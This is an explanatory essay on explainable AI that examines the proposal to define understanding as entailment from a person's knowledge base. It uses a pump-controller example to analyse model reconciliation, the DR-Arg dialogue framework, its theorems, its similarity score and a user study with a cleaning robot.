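# Understanding as entailment from a person's beliefs, and what the definition misses

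## When do a person's beliefs entail a claim?

Explainable AI research tries to make the decisions of computer systems intelligible to the people who use them. Some researchers in the field who work with formal logic have proposed that, roughly, a person understands a system's decision when the decision follows logically from what the person believes. This definition can be written in one line of symbols, and researchers have already built algorithms on it. Philosophers have written about understanding since Plato, and many of them would say that it requires more. Whether they are right depends partly on what "follows logically" means.

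The explainer gives an explanation, the explainee receives it, and the explanandum is the fact or decision that needs explaining. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the explainer is an AI agent and the explainee is a human user, which is the usual arrangement.

In a simple example, a pump fills a tank, and a controller stops the pump when the tank is full and the outlet valve is closed. An operator finds that the pump has stopped. The controller is the explainer, the operator is the explainee, and the explanandum is that the pump stops.

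### Knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a finite set of formulas that represents what an agent believes. Despite the name, the formulas need not be true.

The formulas here belong to propositional logic, the simplest logic in common use. Its smallest parts, the atoms, stand for whole sentences that are either true or false. The pump needs three of them: f for "the tank is full", v for "the outlet valve is closed" and s for "the pump stops". Connectives build longer formulas out of atoms: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". The controller's knowledge base, with R for explainer, is

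KB_R = {f, v, f∧v→s}

or in words, two readings and a rule.

In classical logic, A→B is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to "not A, or B". The rule f∧v→s therefore excludes only the state in which the tank is full, the valve is closed and the pump is running. It does not mean that the full tank makes the pump stop. Gottlob Frege, who introduced formal deduction systems in 1879, remarked that his symbols leave out the causal connection in the word "if" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic*, 2023).

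### Entailment, checked by hand

An assignment makes each atom either true or false. A knowledge base entails a formula φ, written KB ⊨ φ, when φ is true under every assignment that makes the whole knowledge base true. It is often easier to look for a counterexample, an assignment that makes the whole knowledge base true and φ false. If there is none, the entailment holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces the modern form of this definition to the logician Alfred Tarski in 1936.

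Three atoms allow 2³ = 8 assignments, few enough to write out. The last two columns show which assignments make the controller's whole knowledge base true, and which make a knowledge base without v true.

| f | v | s | f∧v→s | All of {f, v, f∧v→s} true? | All of {f, f∧v→s} true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | yes | yes |
| T | T | F | F | no | no |
| T | F | T | T | no | yes |
| T | F | F | T | no | yes |
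| F | T | T | T | no | no |
| F | T | F | T | no | no |
| F | F | T | T | no | no |
| F | F | F | T | no | no |

Only the top row makes all three of the controller's formulas true, and s is true in that row, so KB_R ⊨ s. We can also show this without the table, because any assignment that makes f and v true makes f∧v true, and then the rule can be true only if s is true.

Now suppose the operator knows the rule and can see the tank gauge but not the valve. Her knowledge base is {f, f∧v→s}, which is true in three rows. One of them is a counterexample, because the tank is full, the valve is open and the pump is running, so her beliefs do not entail s. They do not entail ¬s either, because s is true in the other two rows.

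If we remove the rule instead of the valve reading, the remaining set {f, v} also fails to entail s, because f and v are both true and s is false in the second row. A trainee might have only these beliefs if they can read every dial in the room but have never learned how the controller uses the readings.

Whether KB_R entails s doesn't depend on the readings being right. If the level sensor has jammed and the tank is half empty, f is false, but KB_R still entails s. Entailment guarantees a true conclusion only when the premises are true.

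### Self-entailment, monotonicity and explosion

Every formula s entails itself, written {s} ⊨ s, because any assignment that makes s true makes s true. So an operator who believes only that the pump stops, perhaps because a colleague mentioned it, has a knowledge base that entails that the pump stops. Tarski's conditions on logical consequence in general also require any set of claims to be among its own consequences.

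Adding premises never removes a consequence, a property logicians call monotonicity (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*). This follows from the definition of entailment, because an assignment that makes the larger set of premises true also makes the smaller set true, and so makes true whatever the smaller set entails.

People sometimes withdraw a conclusion when they learn more. Suppose the operator believes everything in KB_R and then learns that a maintenance override is on (o) and that the override keeps the pump running (o→¬s). She would drop the conclusion that the pump stops, but in classical logic it still follows. To get rid of it, she has to remove a belief or replace the rule with a more careful one, such as f∧v∧¬o→s. Logicians have built non-monotonic logics to model this kind of reasoning. Others have objected to monotonicity for a different reason,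 because the extra premise may play no part in reaching the conclusion. They developed relevant logics, which drop monotonicity.

The override also makes the operator's beliefs inconsistent, which is a worse problem. With o and o→¬s added, the knowledge base entails both s and ¬s, so no assignment makes all five formulas true. An inconsistent set entails every claim, because a counterexample would have to make the whole set true, and no assignment does. The operator's beliefs now entail both that the tank contains milk (m) and that it does not. Ordinary inference steps give the same result. From s we can infer "s or m", and from "s or m" together with ¬s we can infer m.

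Researchers usually require consistency as a safeguard. Vasileiou and colleagues assume that their knowledge bases are consistent unless they specify otherwise. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) cites a popular definition of explanation that includes the same safeguard. Given a theory T, a set of formulas E explains an observation O if T and E together entail O and are consistent with each other. Let T be {f, f∧v→s}, the beliefs of the operator who cannot see the valve, and let O be s. Then {v} correctly counts as an explanation. Adding {¬f} to T would also entail s, but only by contradicting f, so the consistency condition excludes it. However, {s} meets both conditions, so "The pump stopped because the pump stopped" also counts as an explanation.

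### Entailment and derivation

Entailment is a relation between a set of formulas and a formula. It holds or fails to hold whether or not anyone notices. A derivation is a sequence of steps that someone carries out. In a formal system, each entry in the sequence must be an axiom, a member of the starting set, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier entries. For the pump the sequence is short:

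1. f (from the knowledge base)
2. v (from the knowledge base)
3. f∧v (from 1 and 2)
4. f∧v→s (from the knowledge base)
5. s (from 3 and 4)

The last step uses modus ponens, the rule that leads from A and A→B to B.

In classical propositional logic, whenever a knowledge base entails a formula, some correct sequence of this kind ends in it. Logicians call this completeness. The difference between entailment and derivation still matters when the subject is a person, because the operator may never have gone through the steps of that sequence.

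Gilbert Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, thought that people often confuse entailment with reasoning. Reasoning, he argued, is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them, whereas modus ponens is not about belief. Suppose an operator believes everything in KB_R but can plainly hear the pump running. Her beliefs entail that it stops, but she should check the level sensor rather than conclude that it has. Harman also pointed out that people often have no reason to draw a conclusion even when they have no evidence against it, because the mind is finite and most consequences of what a person believes are clutter.

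He did allow that people believe some things implicitly, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply them. An operator who believes all three of the controller's formulas probably believes s in that way. But not all entailments are obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the hypothetical example of a claim that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe, so nobody will ever derive it.

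### Understanding that, understanding why, understanding a subject

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes the three kinds of understanding that philosophers of knowledge discuss most. The first is understanding *that* something is so, which the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig calls propositional understanding. The second is understanding *why* something is so. The third is objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole subject matter, such as politics or the theory of evolution.

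The operator can have any of these without the next. She understands that the pump has stopped as soon as she notices the silence, and here "understands" is hardly different from "knows". To understand why it stopped, she needs to know about the tank, the valve and how they affect the pump. Understanding the control system would also include understanding why the rule involves the valve at all and what happens when a sensor fails. The philosopher Stephen Grimm suggests thinking of the object of this kind of understanding as a structure whose parts depend on one another.

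This matters for a definition in terms of entailment because only a formula, such as s, can stand to the right of ⊨. "Why s" and "the control system" are not formulas. If entailment is to capture understanding why s, the explanation must come from the formulas on the left.

There is a respectable precedent for hoping that they can. Carl Hempel, an influential twentieth-century theorist of scientific explanation, held that we explain an event by inferring a description of it from initial conditions and a law. To explain why a metal bar rusted, we infer that it rusts from the moisture in the air, the make-up of the bar, and a law connecting these with rust. The controller's knowledge base has the same structure, with f and v as the conditions and f∧v→s in place of the law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim called views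 like Hempel's explanatory internalism, because they take the connections a person grasps to be between her own beliefs. Externalists hold that what she grasps is out in the world, which for the pump would be whatever physically links the level sensor to the motor.

### The entailment criterion

Under the entailment criterion, an explainee understands a claim φ when her knowledge base, KB_E, entails it (KB_E ⊨ φ). Vasileiou and colleagues use nearly this wording, although the contents of KB_E differ between published versions. For the operator who cannot see the valve, KB_E is {f, f∧v→s}. This does not entail that the pump stops (s), so by this criterion she does not yet understand that it does. When the controller tells her that the valve is closed (v), she adds v to KB_E, which then entails s, and she meets the criterion.

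Engineers like this criterion because it is exact. Once KB_E and φ are specified, KB_E either entails φ or does not, and nobody has to judge whether the operator seems to understand.

A machine can also check entailment. KB ⊨ φ holds exactly when no assignment makes KB and ¬φ true together. In the pump example, no assignment satisfies {f, v, f∧v→s, ¬s}, so the KB entails s. Writing out a truth table is impractical for larger cases, since n atoms need 2ⁿ rows and 30 atoms already need more than a billion. No known method is fast on every input, but programs can still handle many large cases in practice. Vasileiou and colleagues ran their experiments on knowledge bases of sizes from the hundreds into the tens of thousands. The approach also extends beyond propositional logic. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) presents an algorithm that finds a smallest set of the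 agent's formulas to give the human, and it works for any system of constraints in which a machine can decide whether a subset is satisfiable.

The right explanation also depends on what the person already knows. The operator who cannot see the valve needs to be told about it. The trainee who can read the dials needs the rule, and the engineer who wrote the rule and has the readings needs no explanation. If the controller printed its whole program for each of them, they would all get the same explanation even though they lack different information.

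The drawback is that somebody has to fill in KB_E, and the operator's beliefs are not stored anywhere the controller can read. Vasileiou and colleagues fault earlier methods for assuming that the AI already has a model of the user, which may be wrong. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) instead has the agent use a probability distribution over what the human believes.

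## How is understanding defined as entailment?

The definition came out of research on robots that plan. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) considered a robot whose plan is good but looks wrong to the person watching. They argued that this happens because the robot and the person have different models of the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and does. The robot can either change its plan to suit the person's model or correct the person's model until the plan looks right. They called the second approach model reconciliation.

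Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may fall over. To carry a block to another spot, it picks up the block, tucks (which also makes it crouch), drives, and puts the block down. The person thinks that Fetch can simply drive, so the best plan in her model has three steps and leaves out the tuck. Fetch therefore tells her that driving requires a tucked arm. After this correction, no plan in her model is better than the robot's.

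Her model still omits that driving also requires crouching and that tucking makes Fetch crouch. If someone told her only that driving requires crouching, the plan would stop making sense to her, because in her model no step in the plan makes Fetch crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues recognized this weakness. They call the shortest correction that makes the plan optimal a minimally complete explanation, and they define a stricter, more detailed kind that remains valid after any further true correction.

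They also make two large assumptions: that the robot already has the person's model, written in the same planning language as its own, and that the person can work out an optimal plan as well as the planner can.

### From plans to formulas

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* applies the idea to logic. The explainer's knowledge base entails φ and the explainee's does not (KB_R ⊨ φ and KB_E ⊭ φ). The task is to find the fewest formulas in KB_R that make KB_E entail φ when added to it. Planning is a special case. If the robot's plan takes n steps, φ is the claim that no shorter plan works. This is a conjunction of the claims that the goal is not reached after 0 steps, after 1 step, and so on up to n − 1.

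If the two knowledge bases contradict each other, the algorithm first deletes just enough formulas from KB_E to remove the conflict. This step resembles belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs to include new information and remain consistent. The traditional goal of belief revision is to keep as many old beliefs as possible, whereas the goal of model reconciliation is to keep the explanation short.

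To see how the algorithm finds a shortest explanation, suppose that the controller also stops the pump when the motor is too hot (h), and that the motor is in fact too hot:

KB_R = {f, v, f∧v→s, h, h→s}

KB_E is again {f, f∧v→s}, the beliefs of the operator who cannot see the valve. She lacks v, h and h→s. Adding v alone would be enough to entail s, while the other route needs both h and h→s. A person can see this here but not with thousands of formulas, so the algorithm guesses and learns from the guesses that fail.

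Suppose a guess fails, so that KB_E and the guess together still allow s to be false. The algorithm then adds as many of the other candidates as it can while s can still be false. The candidates it has to leave out form a correction set. Any explanation that works must contain at least one member of that set, because everything outside the set is compatible with the pump running. The next guess is a smallest set that contains at least one member of every correction set found so far. Such a set is a hitting set. For the pump, the search can go like this:

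1. The algorithm guesses that the operator needs nothing. This fails. It can add h→s and still have s false, but not v or h, so the first correction set is {v, h}.
2. Either v or h would hit that set. It tries h. This fails too, because the operator does not know what a hot motor does. This time it has to leave out v and h→s, so the second correction set is {v, h→s}.
3. Only v hits both sets on its own. It tries v, and KB_E now entails s.

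The answer {v} must be a smallest explanation, because every explanation that works must share an element with both sets, and no smaller set does. The operator therefore learns about the valve but not the motor, although the heat alone would have stopped the pump.

The method is much faster than searching through models when the person's model has many gaps. In one set of planning tests, every action in the person's model was missing several preconditions and effects. The earlier search never finished within 1,500 seconds, while the new algorithm took between a fifth of a second and a little over two minutes. The new algorithm can't always be fast, because deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is believed to be harder in general than checking entailment.

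An explanation can be relatively short and still contain many formulas. In a test unrelated to planning, the explanation contained 708. By the entailment criterion, a person who accepted all of them would understand the conclusion.

### Reconciling by conversation

Both methods need a copy of the explainee's model. In *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022), the robot has no such copy and learns about the human through dialogue. In their example, block a sits on block b, and the goal is to have b on top of a. The robot's plan takes four actions. The human objects that one action, stacking b on a, is enough. The robot replies that it must be holding b first, so the human suggests picking up b and then stacking it. The robot replies that it cannot pick up b while another block is on top of it. The human then agrees, because the best plan in her model now also takes four actions.

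She is still wrong about what unstacking a block requires, and the robot could not have learned this from the conversation. Dung and Son show that a different task would have exposed the mistake. Their "human" is a program that computes best plans from its own model, and they assume that neither side lies or misunderstands the other.

Vasileiou and colleagues designed their dialogue framework, DR-Arg, to work outside planning. The explainee asks about a decision φ that KB_R entails and KB_E does not. The dialogue is meant to make KB_E entail φ, so that she meets the entailment criterion for understanding.

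### Understanding without agreement

In the 2024 conference version of DR-Arg, KB_E unusually holds the explainee's approximation of what the *explainer* knows, and it can start empty.

Suppose the operator is sure that the level sensor has jammed and the tank is half empty, so she does not believe f. She may still know that the controller records the tank as full, in which case f belongs in KB_E. If v and the rule are there too, KB_E entails s, and she counts as understanding a decision that she thinks is a mistake. This is sensible, since people often understand decisions they disagree with. For the same reason, Vasileiou and colleagues let participants close a dialogue with a move named "understand" rather than "agree" or "accept".

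The criterion's meaning depends on what KB_E represents. If KB_E holds the operator's own beliefs, KB_E ⊨ s means that her beliefs entail that the pump stops. If KB_E holds her picture of the controller's knowledge, it means only that what she thinks the controller knows entails that the pump stops. On the second reading, DR-Arg has no separate knowledge base for the operator's own opinions, so if she disagrees with the controller, the formulas in KB_E do not record it.

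### Arguments and moves

An argument for φ from a knowledge base is a pair ⟨Γ, φ⟩, where Γ is a consistent set of premises from the knowledge base that entails φ, and no proper subset of Γ entails φ. One argument from the controller's knowledge base is ⟨{f, v, f∧v→s}, s⟩. If we added h to the premises, the pair would no longer be an argument, because s follows without h.

Two arguments are counterarguments to each other when their premises cannot all be true together. An operator who thinks the override is on, and that the override keeps the pump running, can answer with ⟨{o, o→¬s}, ¬s⟩.

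The participants take turns, and a public record keeps everything they put forward. They have four moves:

- **Query.** Only the explainee can make this move, and she opens the dialogue with it. Later she can query any premise the explainer has used, as long as she has not asked about it before and KB_E does not already entail it.
- **Support.** Only the explainer can make this move. It answers a query with an argument that it has not used yet.
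- **Refute.** Either side can put forward a new counterargument to something the other has said, and can borrow formulas from the other's record to build it.
- **Understand.** Either side can make this move, but only when it has no other move left.

The explainee objects if she can, asks a question if she cannot object, and says "understand" if she can do neither, which ends the dialogue. The explainer answers a question if there is one. If there isn't, it objects if it can and otherwise says "understand".

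### A nine-move dialogue

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the rules with an example in bare letters. With sentences about the pump in place of their letters, the controller's knowledge base becomes

KB_R = {f, v, f∧v→s, a, a→¬o, k, k→a}

Besides the tank, the valve and the rule, it records that the controller is in automatic mode (a), that the override is off in automatic mode (a→¬o), that the key on the panel points to "auto" (k), and that this key position puts the controller in automatic mode (k→a). The operator pictures the controller's knowledge quite differently:

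KB_E = {o, o→¬s, t, t∧f→¬k}

She believes that the override is on and keeps the pump running. She also believes that the weekly test is under way (t) and that, during a test with a full tank, the key does not point to "auto". So KB_E entails ¬s, and she is puzzled that the controller stopped the pump.

| Move | Speaker | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | query | Why s? |
| 2 | Controller | support | f, v and f∧v→s, therefore s |
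| 3 | Operator | refute | o and o→¬s, therefore ¬s |
| 4 | Controller | refute | a and a→¬o, therefore ¬o |
| 5 | Operator | query | Why a? |
| 6 | Controller | support | k and k→a, therefore a |
| 7 | Operator | refute | t, f and t∧f→¬k, therefore ¬k |
| 8 | Controller | understand | |
| 9 | Operator | understand | |

In move 7 the operator uses f, which the controller introduced in move 2. Her objection is a good one, because if the key does not point to "auto", the controller loses its reason for a, and therefore its reason for thinking that the override is off. The controller never replies, but the dialogue still counts as a success.

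Under a strict reading, the rules should not let the exchange end there. The controller could still put forward the unused argument ⟨{k}, k⟩, which has k as both premise and conclusion and contradicts the operator's objection. The operator could also still ask why the controller takes the valve to be closed, since she has not asked this and KB_E does not entail that the valve is closed.

Vasileiou and colleagues also run the same two knowledge bases through an older persuasion protocol, in which the explainer tries to get the explainee to accept the claim. The explainer concedes after eight moves without persuading her. In an information-seeking protocol, the explainee accepts the three premises one after another and has no chance to object.

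### What happens to the objection

After the dialogue, the operator updates KB_E. When she takes in an argument with premises Γ, the update rule gives her

(KB_E ∪ Γ) \ M

She adds all of Γ, then removes a set M of her old formulas to make the result consistent. M must be minimal, meaning that removing only part of it would leave an inconsistency, and it cannot contain anything from Γ. She starts with the controller's latest argument and works backwards until KB_E entails everything she asked about, in this case s and a.

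In the published example, she ends up with all seven of the controller's formulas and loses two of her own, o and t∧f→¬k. The controller had argued against o, but nobody had argued against t∧f→¬k, the rule behind her last objection. She drops this rule because it conflicts with the new formulas, though the definition would have allowed her to drop t instead.

Whether this is a fault depends on what KB_E contains. If it contains her beliefs about what the controller knows, the controller's report that it has recorded the key as "auto" more or less settles the matter, since she was wrong about what it had recorded. If it contains her own beliefs about the key, she has given up a reasonable objection without getting an answer.

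One-shot reconciliation would have needed fewer changes, since adding f, v and f∧v→s and removing o is enough to make KB_E entail s. But KB_E would still entail that the key does not point to "auto", which contradicts the controller. Vasileiou and colleagues hope dialogue will clear up leftover mistakes of this sort, and they use the similarity between the two knowledge bases as a rough measure of understanding.

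### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem is that every dialogue ends, because both knowledge bases are finite, nobody may repeat a query or an argument, and a participant with nothing left to ask or argue can always say "understand". The proof has a small gap, since even the single premise f supports infinitely many arguments if ⟨{f}, f⟩ and ⟨{f}, f∧f⟩ count as different. Restricting the participants to a finite set of claims fixes this.

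We can infer little from the theorem about the operator's state of mind when the dialogue ends. She is allowed to say "understand" only when she has no question or objection left, so the word shows that she has no other move to make. Reaching that point took as many as 556 moves on average in simulations with large and conflicting knowledge bases, and a person would probably have given up long before then.

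The second theorem is that every dialogue that ends is successful. A dialogue is successful if, after the explainee updates KB_E with some of the explainer's arguments, KB_E entails everything she asked about. This is because KB_R entails any φ she asks about, so the explainer has an argument for φ and puts it forward. Once the explainee adds the argument's premises to KB_E, KB_E entails φ. If her old formulas contradict the premises, the update rule removes old formulas and keeps the new ones.

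Move 2 settles the outcome for the operator's first question. The controller's first reply contains f, v and f∧v→s, and updating KB_E with these alone makes it entail s. Nothing the operator says afterwards can change that. The later moves matter only for her second question and for what else she learns.

The theorem shows that the explainer can always produce entailment if the explainee adds the premises the explainer offers, but not that a person will add them, remember them or combine them. Even a text file could meet this definition of understanding, since its contents entail s once someone pastes in the controller's formulas and deletes the lines that clash with them.

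Vasileiou and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that KB_E is only what the explainee thinks the explainer knows, so she should accept the explainer's word for it without hesitation. This is a fair reason to expect her to accept the premises, but not to expect her to see how s follows from them, and the proof does not depend on her seeing this.

### Explanation as a transfer of understanding

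An earlier theory of explanatory dialogue did require the explainee to follow the inferences. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, describes an explanation as a transfer of understanding from one participant in a dialogue to another. For the explanation to succeed, the speaker has to supply a chain of inferences that ends in the claim. The explainee has to understand every premise and inference in the chain and come away understanding what she asked about. An operator who accepts f, v and f∧v→s, but cannot see what they have to do with the pump's stopping, meets DR-Arg's conditions but not Walton's.

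However, these conditions for understanding themselves use the word "understand", and Walton admits that such circularity is hard to avoid. To make the notion firmer, he models a participant's understanding on her commitments, the statements she has gone on record as accepting. He prefers commitments to beliefs because commitments are visible to the other participant. DR-Arg avoids the circularity by replacing Walton's "understands" with ⊨, but this loses the condition about inferences.

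The two accounts also differ in whether the person already accepts the claim. For Walton, an argument gives someone reasons to accept a claim she doubts, while an explanation helps her understand a claim she already accepts. For example, someone who is told that cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with the right enzymes already accepts that cows can digest grass. DR-Arg, in contrast, starts only if KB_E does not entail the claim. If KB_E held the beliefs of an operator standing beside the silent pump, it would contain s from the start, so DR-Arg would not start, even though she might ask why the pump stopped.

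Walton also discusses people who are confused but cannot say what confuses them. Alison Cawsey built an explanation program called EDGE with a "what?" button for such users. When someone pressed it, the program guessed what had gone wrong. DR-Arg has no such button. To ask a question, the explainee must name the formula she wants the explainer to support.

*Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues* (Arioua and Croitoru, 2015) formalizes one of Walton's dialogue systems and defines success in a third way. The system keeps a list of what the explainee has not yet understood. When she asks for an explanation of s, s goes on the list, and when she says she understands it, s comes off. The dialogue succeeds if the list is empty at the end. In effect, the explainee decides whether she has understood, whereas DR-Arg calculates it.

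People can be wrong about this, and Arioua and Croitoru concede that an empty list does not guarantee understanding. They mention Walton's alternative, in which the explainer then examines the explainee. Their rules improve on bare entailment in one respect, because the explainer may not use anything on the list as a premise. It therefore cannot answer "Why did the pump stop?" with "Because it stopped."

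### What the method needs, and a later version

All the logical methods require that the system's knowledge can be written as formulas. This is easy for a pump controller and feasible for a planner or a scheduling program, but a neural network has no such list of formulas. An engineer could write formulas that imitate the network's decisions, but the user would then understand those formulas, and how much she learned about the network would depend on how faithfully they imitated it. Even for systems that do use formulas, Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that propositional logic may be too weak to express the more complex relationships in real tasks.

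In the doctoral dissertation *Explainable Decision-Making*, Vasileiou (2025) proposes logic as an explanatory layer on top of AI systems, with large language models to put the explanations into ordinary words. The dissertation repeats DR-Arg's definitions and theorems essentially unchanged, and also describes a way to remove terms that the explainee does not know. Suppose the controller's program uses an internal flag x, with the rules f→x and x∧v→s. An operator has no use for x, so an operation called forgetting replaces the two rules with f∧v→s, which has the same consequences for the tank, the valve and the pump.

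Vasileiou warns that forgetting too many terms can reduce the explanation to "why φ? Because φ". To avoid this, the method in the dissertation forgets only enough terms to bring the explanation under a length limit.

A later chapter applies the entailment criterion to a person's own beliefs. Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie is worried, so she expects Charlie to have insomnia. Bob tells her that Charlie does not have insomnia, and explains that Charlie has a coping strategy and that worried people with a coping strategy do not have insomnia. Alice has to give up a belief, perhaps her general one about worried people. Vasileiou cites psychological studies in which people facing a contradiction first look for an explanation, then often change more of their beliefs than consistency requires. The proposed revision method therefore lets Alice drop more than the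 minimum, as long as her revised beliefs entail that Charlie does not have insomnia.

Vasileiou calls the result "explanatory understanding". He describes it informally as Alice being able to produce an explanation of why Charlie does not have insomnia, but the formal definition requires only that her revised beliefs entail that he does not. An example in the dissertation, meant to illustrate the revision method, shows the difference. The whole explanation in this example is the single formula "Charlie does not have insomnia". There are six ways to make Alice's beliefs consistent with the explanation, and three of them keep that formula. Under any of these three, Alice meets the formal definition, although all she has learned is that Charlie does not have insomnia.

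## Has the definition been tested on people?

The definition has not been tested directly on people. Vasileiou and colleagues tested DR-Arg, their dialogue method, on 97 people, and those who could ask questions scored far better on a quiz than those who could not. But they didn't measure what the participants believed, so the study can't show whether the people whose beliefs entailed an answer were the ones who understood it.

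### A score for degrees of understanding

The entailment criterion gives only a yes or a no. To measure progress in understanding, Vasileiou and colleagues score how similar KB_E is to KB_R. The score, Σ, combines two kinds of overlap:

Σ = w · 2|KB_E ∩ KB_R| / (|KB_E| + |KB_R|) + (1 − w) · 2|B_E ∩ B_R| / (|B_E| + |B_R|)

The first fraction compares the formulas in the two knowledge bases. The second compares the literals (atoms and negated atoms) that they entail. B_E is the set of literals that KB_E entails, and B_R is the set that KB_R entails. Each fraction is a Dice index, which is 0 when two sets share nothing and 1 when they are identical. The weight w is 0.5 in what follows, so Σ is the plain average of the two fractions.

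In the nine-move dialogue about the pump, for example, the controller has seven formulas, {f, v, f∧v→s, a, a→¬o, k, k→a}, which entail the six literals f, v, s, a, ¬o and k. The operator starts with {o, o→¬s, t, t∧f→¬k}, which entails o, ¬s and t. They share no literals, so Σ is 0. After the dialogue, the operator takes in the controller's arguments, starting with the latest.

| Premises she adds | Formulas: hers, controller's, shared | Literals: hers, controller's, shared | Σ |
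|---|---|---|---|
| k, k→a | 5, 7, 2 | 5, 6, 2 | 0.35 |
| a, a→¬o | 6, 7, 4 | 4, 6, 3 | 0.61 |
| f, v, f∧v→s | 9, 7, 7 | 7, 6, 6 | 0.90 |

The published value in the middle row is 0.58, because the calculation includes one literal too many. The first row also contains a slip, since it shows her dropping t∧f→¬k before anything contradicts it. If she kept it until she had to give it up, the first score would be 0.32. Neither slip affects the final score of 0.90.

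Vasileiou and colleagues compare the dialogue with a single explanation, which gives her f, v and f∧v→s and removes o. They calculate a score of 0.50, but this leaves out her conclusion ¬o. She still believes o→¬s and can now derive s, so her beliefs entail ¬o, as do the controller's. With ¬o included, she entails six literals and shares four of them with the controller, which raises the score to about 0.56. The dialogue still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

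However, she would also have reached 0.90 if the controller had skipped the conversation and given her all seven formulas at once, because the score depends only on how much of KB_R ends up in KB_E.

The score also rises with shared facts that are irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the controller's knowledge base also contains ten unrelated facts, such as the date and the pump's serial number. One operator knows all ten, and her only other beliefs are the four from the start of the dialogue, so she expects the pump to keep running. Her score is 0.67. Another operator knows none of the ten and believes only f, v and f∧v→s. His beliefs entail that the pump stops, so only he meets the criterion, but his score is 0.31.

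### Simulated dialogues

In the simulations, two programs exchanged arguments about randomly generated formulas. Vasileiou and colleagues used sixteen sizes of knowledge base, from 200 to 800,000, and four levels of conflict between explainer and explainee. They averaged five runs for each of the 64 combinations. The table shows four of these combinations, with gains in Σ in percentage points.

| Size | Conflict level | Moves | Updates to KB_E | Gain from dialogue | Gain from single explanation |
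|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 21 | 5 | 11.50 | 9.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 800,000 | 0.8 | 556 | 287 | 67.60 | 37.76 |

They write that dialogue consistently did better than a single explanation, and it did in 62 of the 64 combinations. The two exceptions, in the middle rows, both had short dialogues with few updates.

By the entailment criterion, the explainee understood the claim by the end of every run, because the success theorem guarantees it. This change from not understanding to understanding raised the score by a tenth of a percentage point in the third row and by more than 67 points in the last. The two figures probably don't both measure how much better the explainee understood the single claim being explained in each dialogue.

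Vasileiou and colleagues also observe that the score rose with the number of updates, and they take this to mean that more updates bring better understanding. But each update copies the explainer's formulas into KB_E, so a rise is to be expected. The simulations show how much information a dialogue can deliver and how long that takes, but not how a person would understand it.

### Ninety-seven people and a robot

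Participants in the study imagined that they had bought a cleaning robot called Roomie and could not get it online. According to the introduction, the app's status was "connected", the internet cable was secure at both ends, and a flashing light suggested that Roomie's internet port was in use.

All participants started by asking why Roomie was disconnected. Forty-nine got a single explanation, which a model reconciliation program computed on the assumption that they knew what was in the introduction. The other 48 could then ask up to four prepared follow-up questions and stop whenever they liked. The follow-ups were meant as counterarguments, but participants picked them from a menu and did not have to construct their own.

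Everyone then took a quiz of four questions, each with four options. The correct answers were that Roomie was offline because of a hardware lock, that paying for the full package had not helped because the licence had expired, that the light was flashing because the battery was low, and that the app showed a connection because it was outdated.

| Group | People | Mean quiz score (out of 4) | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
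|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question only | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference between 0.30 and 2.60 is large and statistically significant. But someone who guessed every answer would score 1.0 on average, so the people with the single explanation did much worse than chance. They gave about 15 correct answers out of 196, whereas guessing would have produced about 49.

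People who know nothing about a topic should score around chance. To score far below it, they need a reason to prefer the wrong options, and the introduction probably gave them one. One wrong option for the flashing light was that the port was in use, as the introduction had suggested. The wrong options for the app included that Roomie really was connected and that all the cables were secure. A participant who trusted the introduction would have picked these. The dialogue group therefore beat an unusually weak baseline. Members of that group who asked only one question scored around chance.

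The low score is also a problem for the entailment criterion. According to the program's model, all 49 people met the criterion once they had read the explanation. But there were only 15 correct answers in the whole quiz, so at most 15 people can have answered the question about the disconnection correctly. The program's model of their beliefs may have been wrong, they may not have taken in the explanation, or the correct quiz answer may have been a different cause from the one emphasized in the explanation. We can't tell which, because nobody measured their beliefs before or after.

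It is also unclear how much the conversation itself helped. People who asked more questions got more of the information that the quiz covered. A third group could have tested this by reading all of Roomie's answers on one page without asking anything. If that group had scored as well as the dialogue group, the extra information would have been enough to explain the result.

Comparing the 11 people who stopped early with the 37 who went on has another problem, because participants chose for themselves whether to continue. The 37 may have been more patient or more interested from the start. All participants could earn up to $2 extra for correct answers, and some may have cared about this more than others.

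The quiz mostly tests memory, because every question is about a situation that Roomie had already explained. A participant who remembers the words "battery low" can answer the question about the light without knowing how the two are connected.

A different study, in Vasileiou's dissertation, compared explanations that all entail the same conclusion. In it, 120 people rated a robot's explanation of why it had sent data about a rock. The full version has five formulas: there is a rock here; the robot's hand is empty; if both are true, it takes a sample; if it takes a sample, it has an analysis; and if it has an analysis, it sends the data. The shortest version has two: there is a rock here, and if there is a rock here, the robot sends the data.

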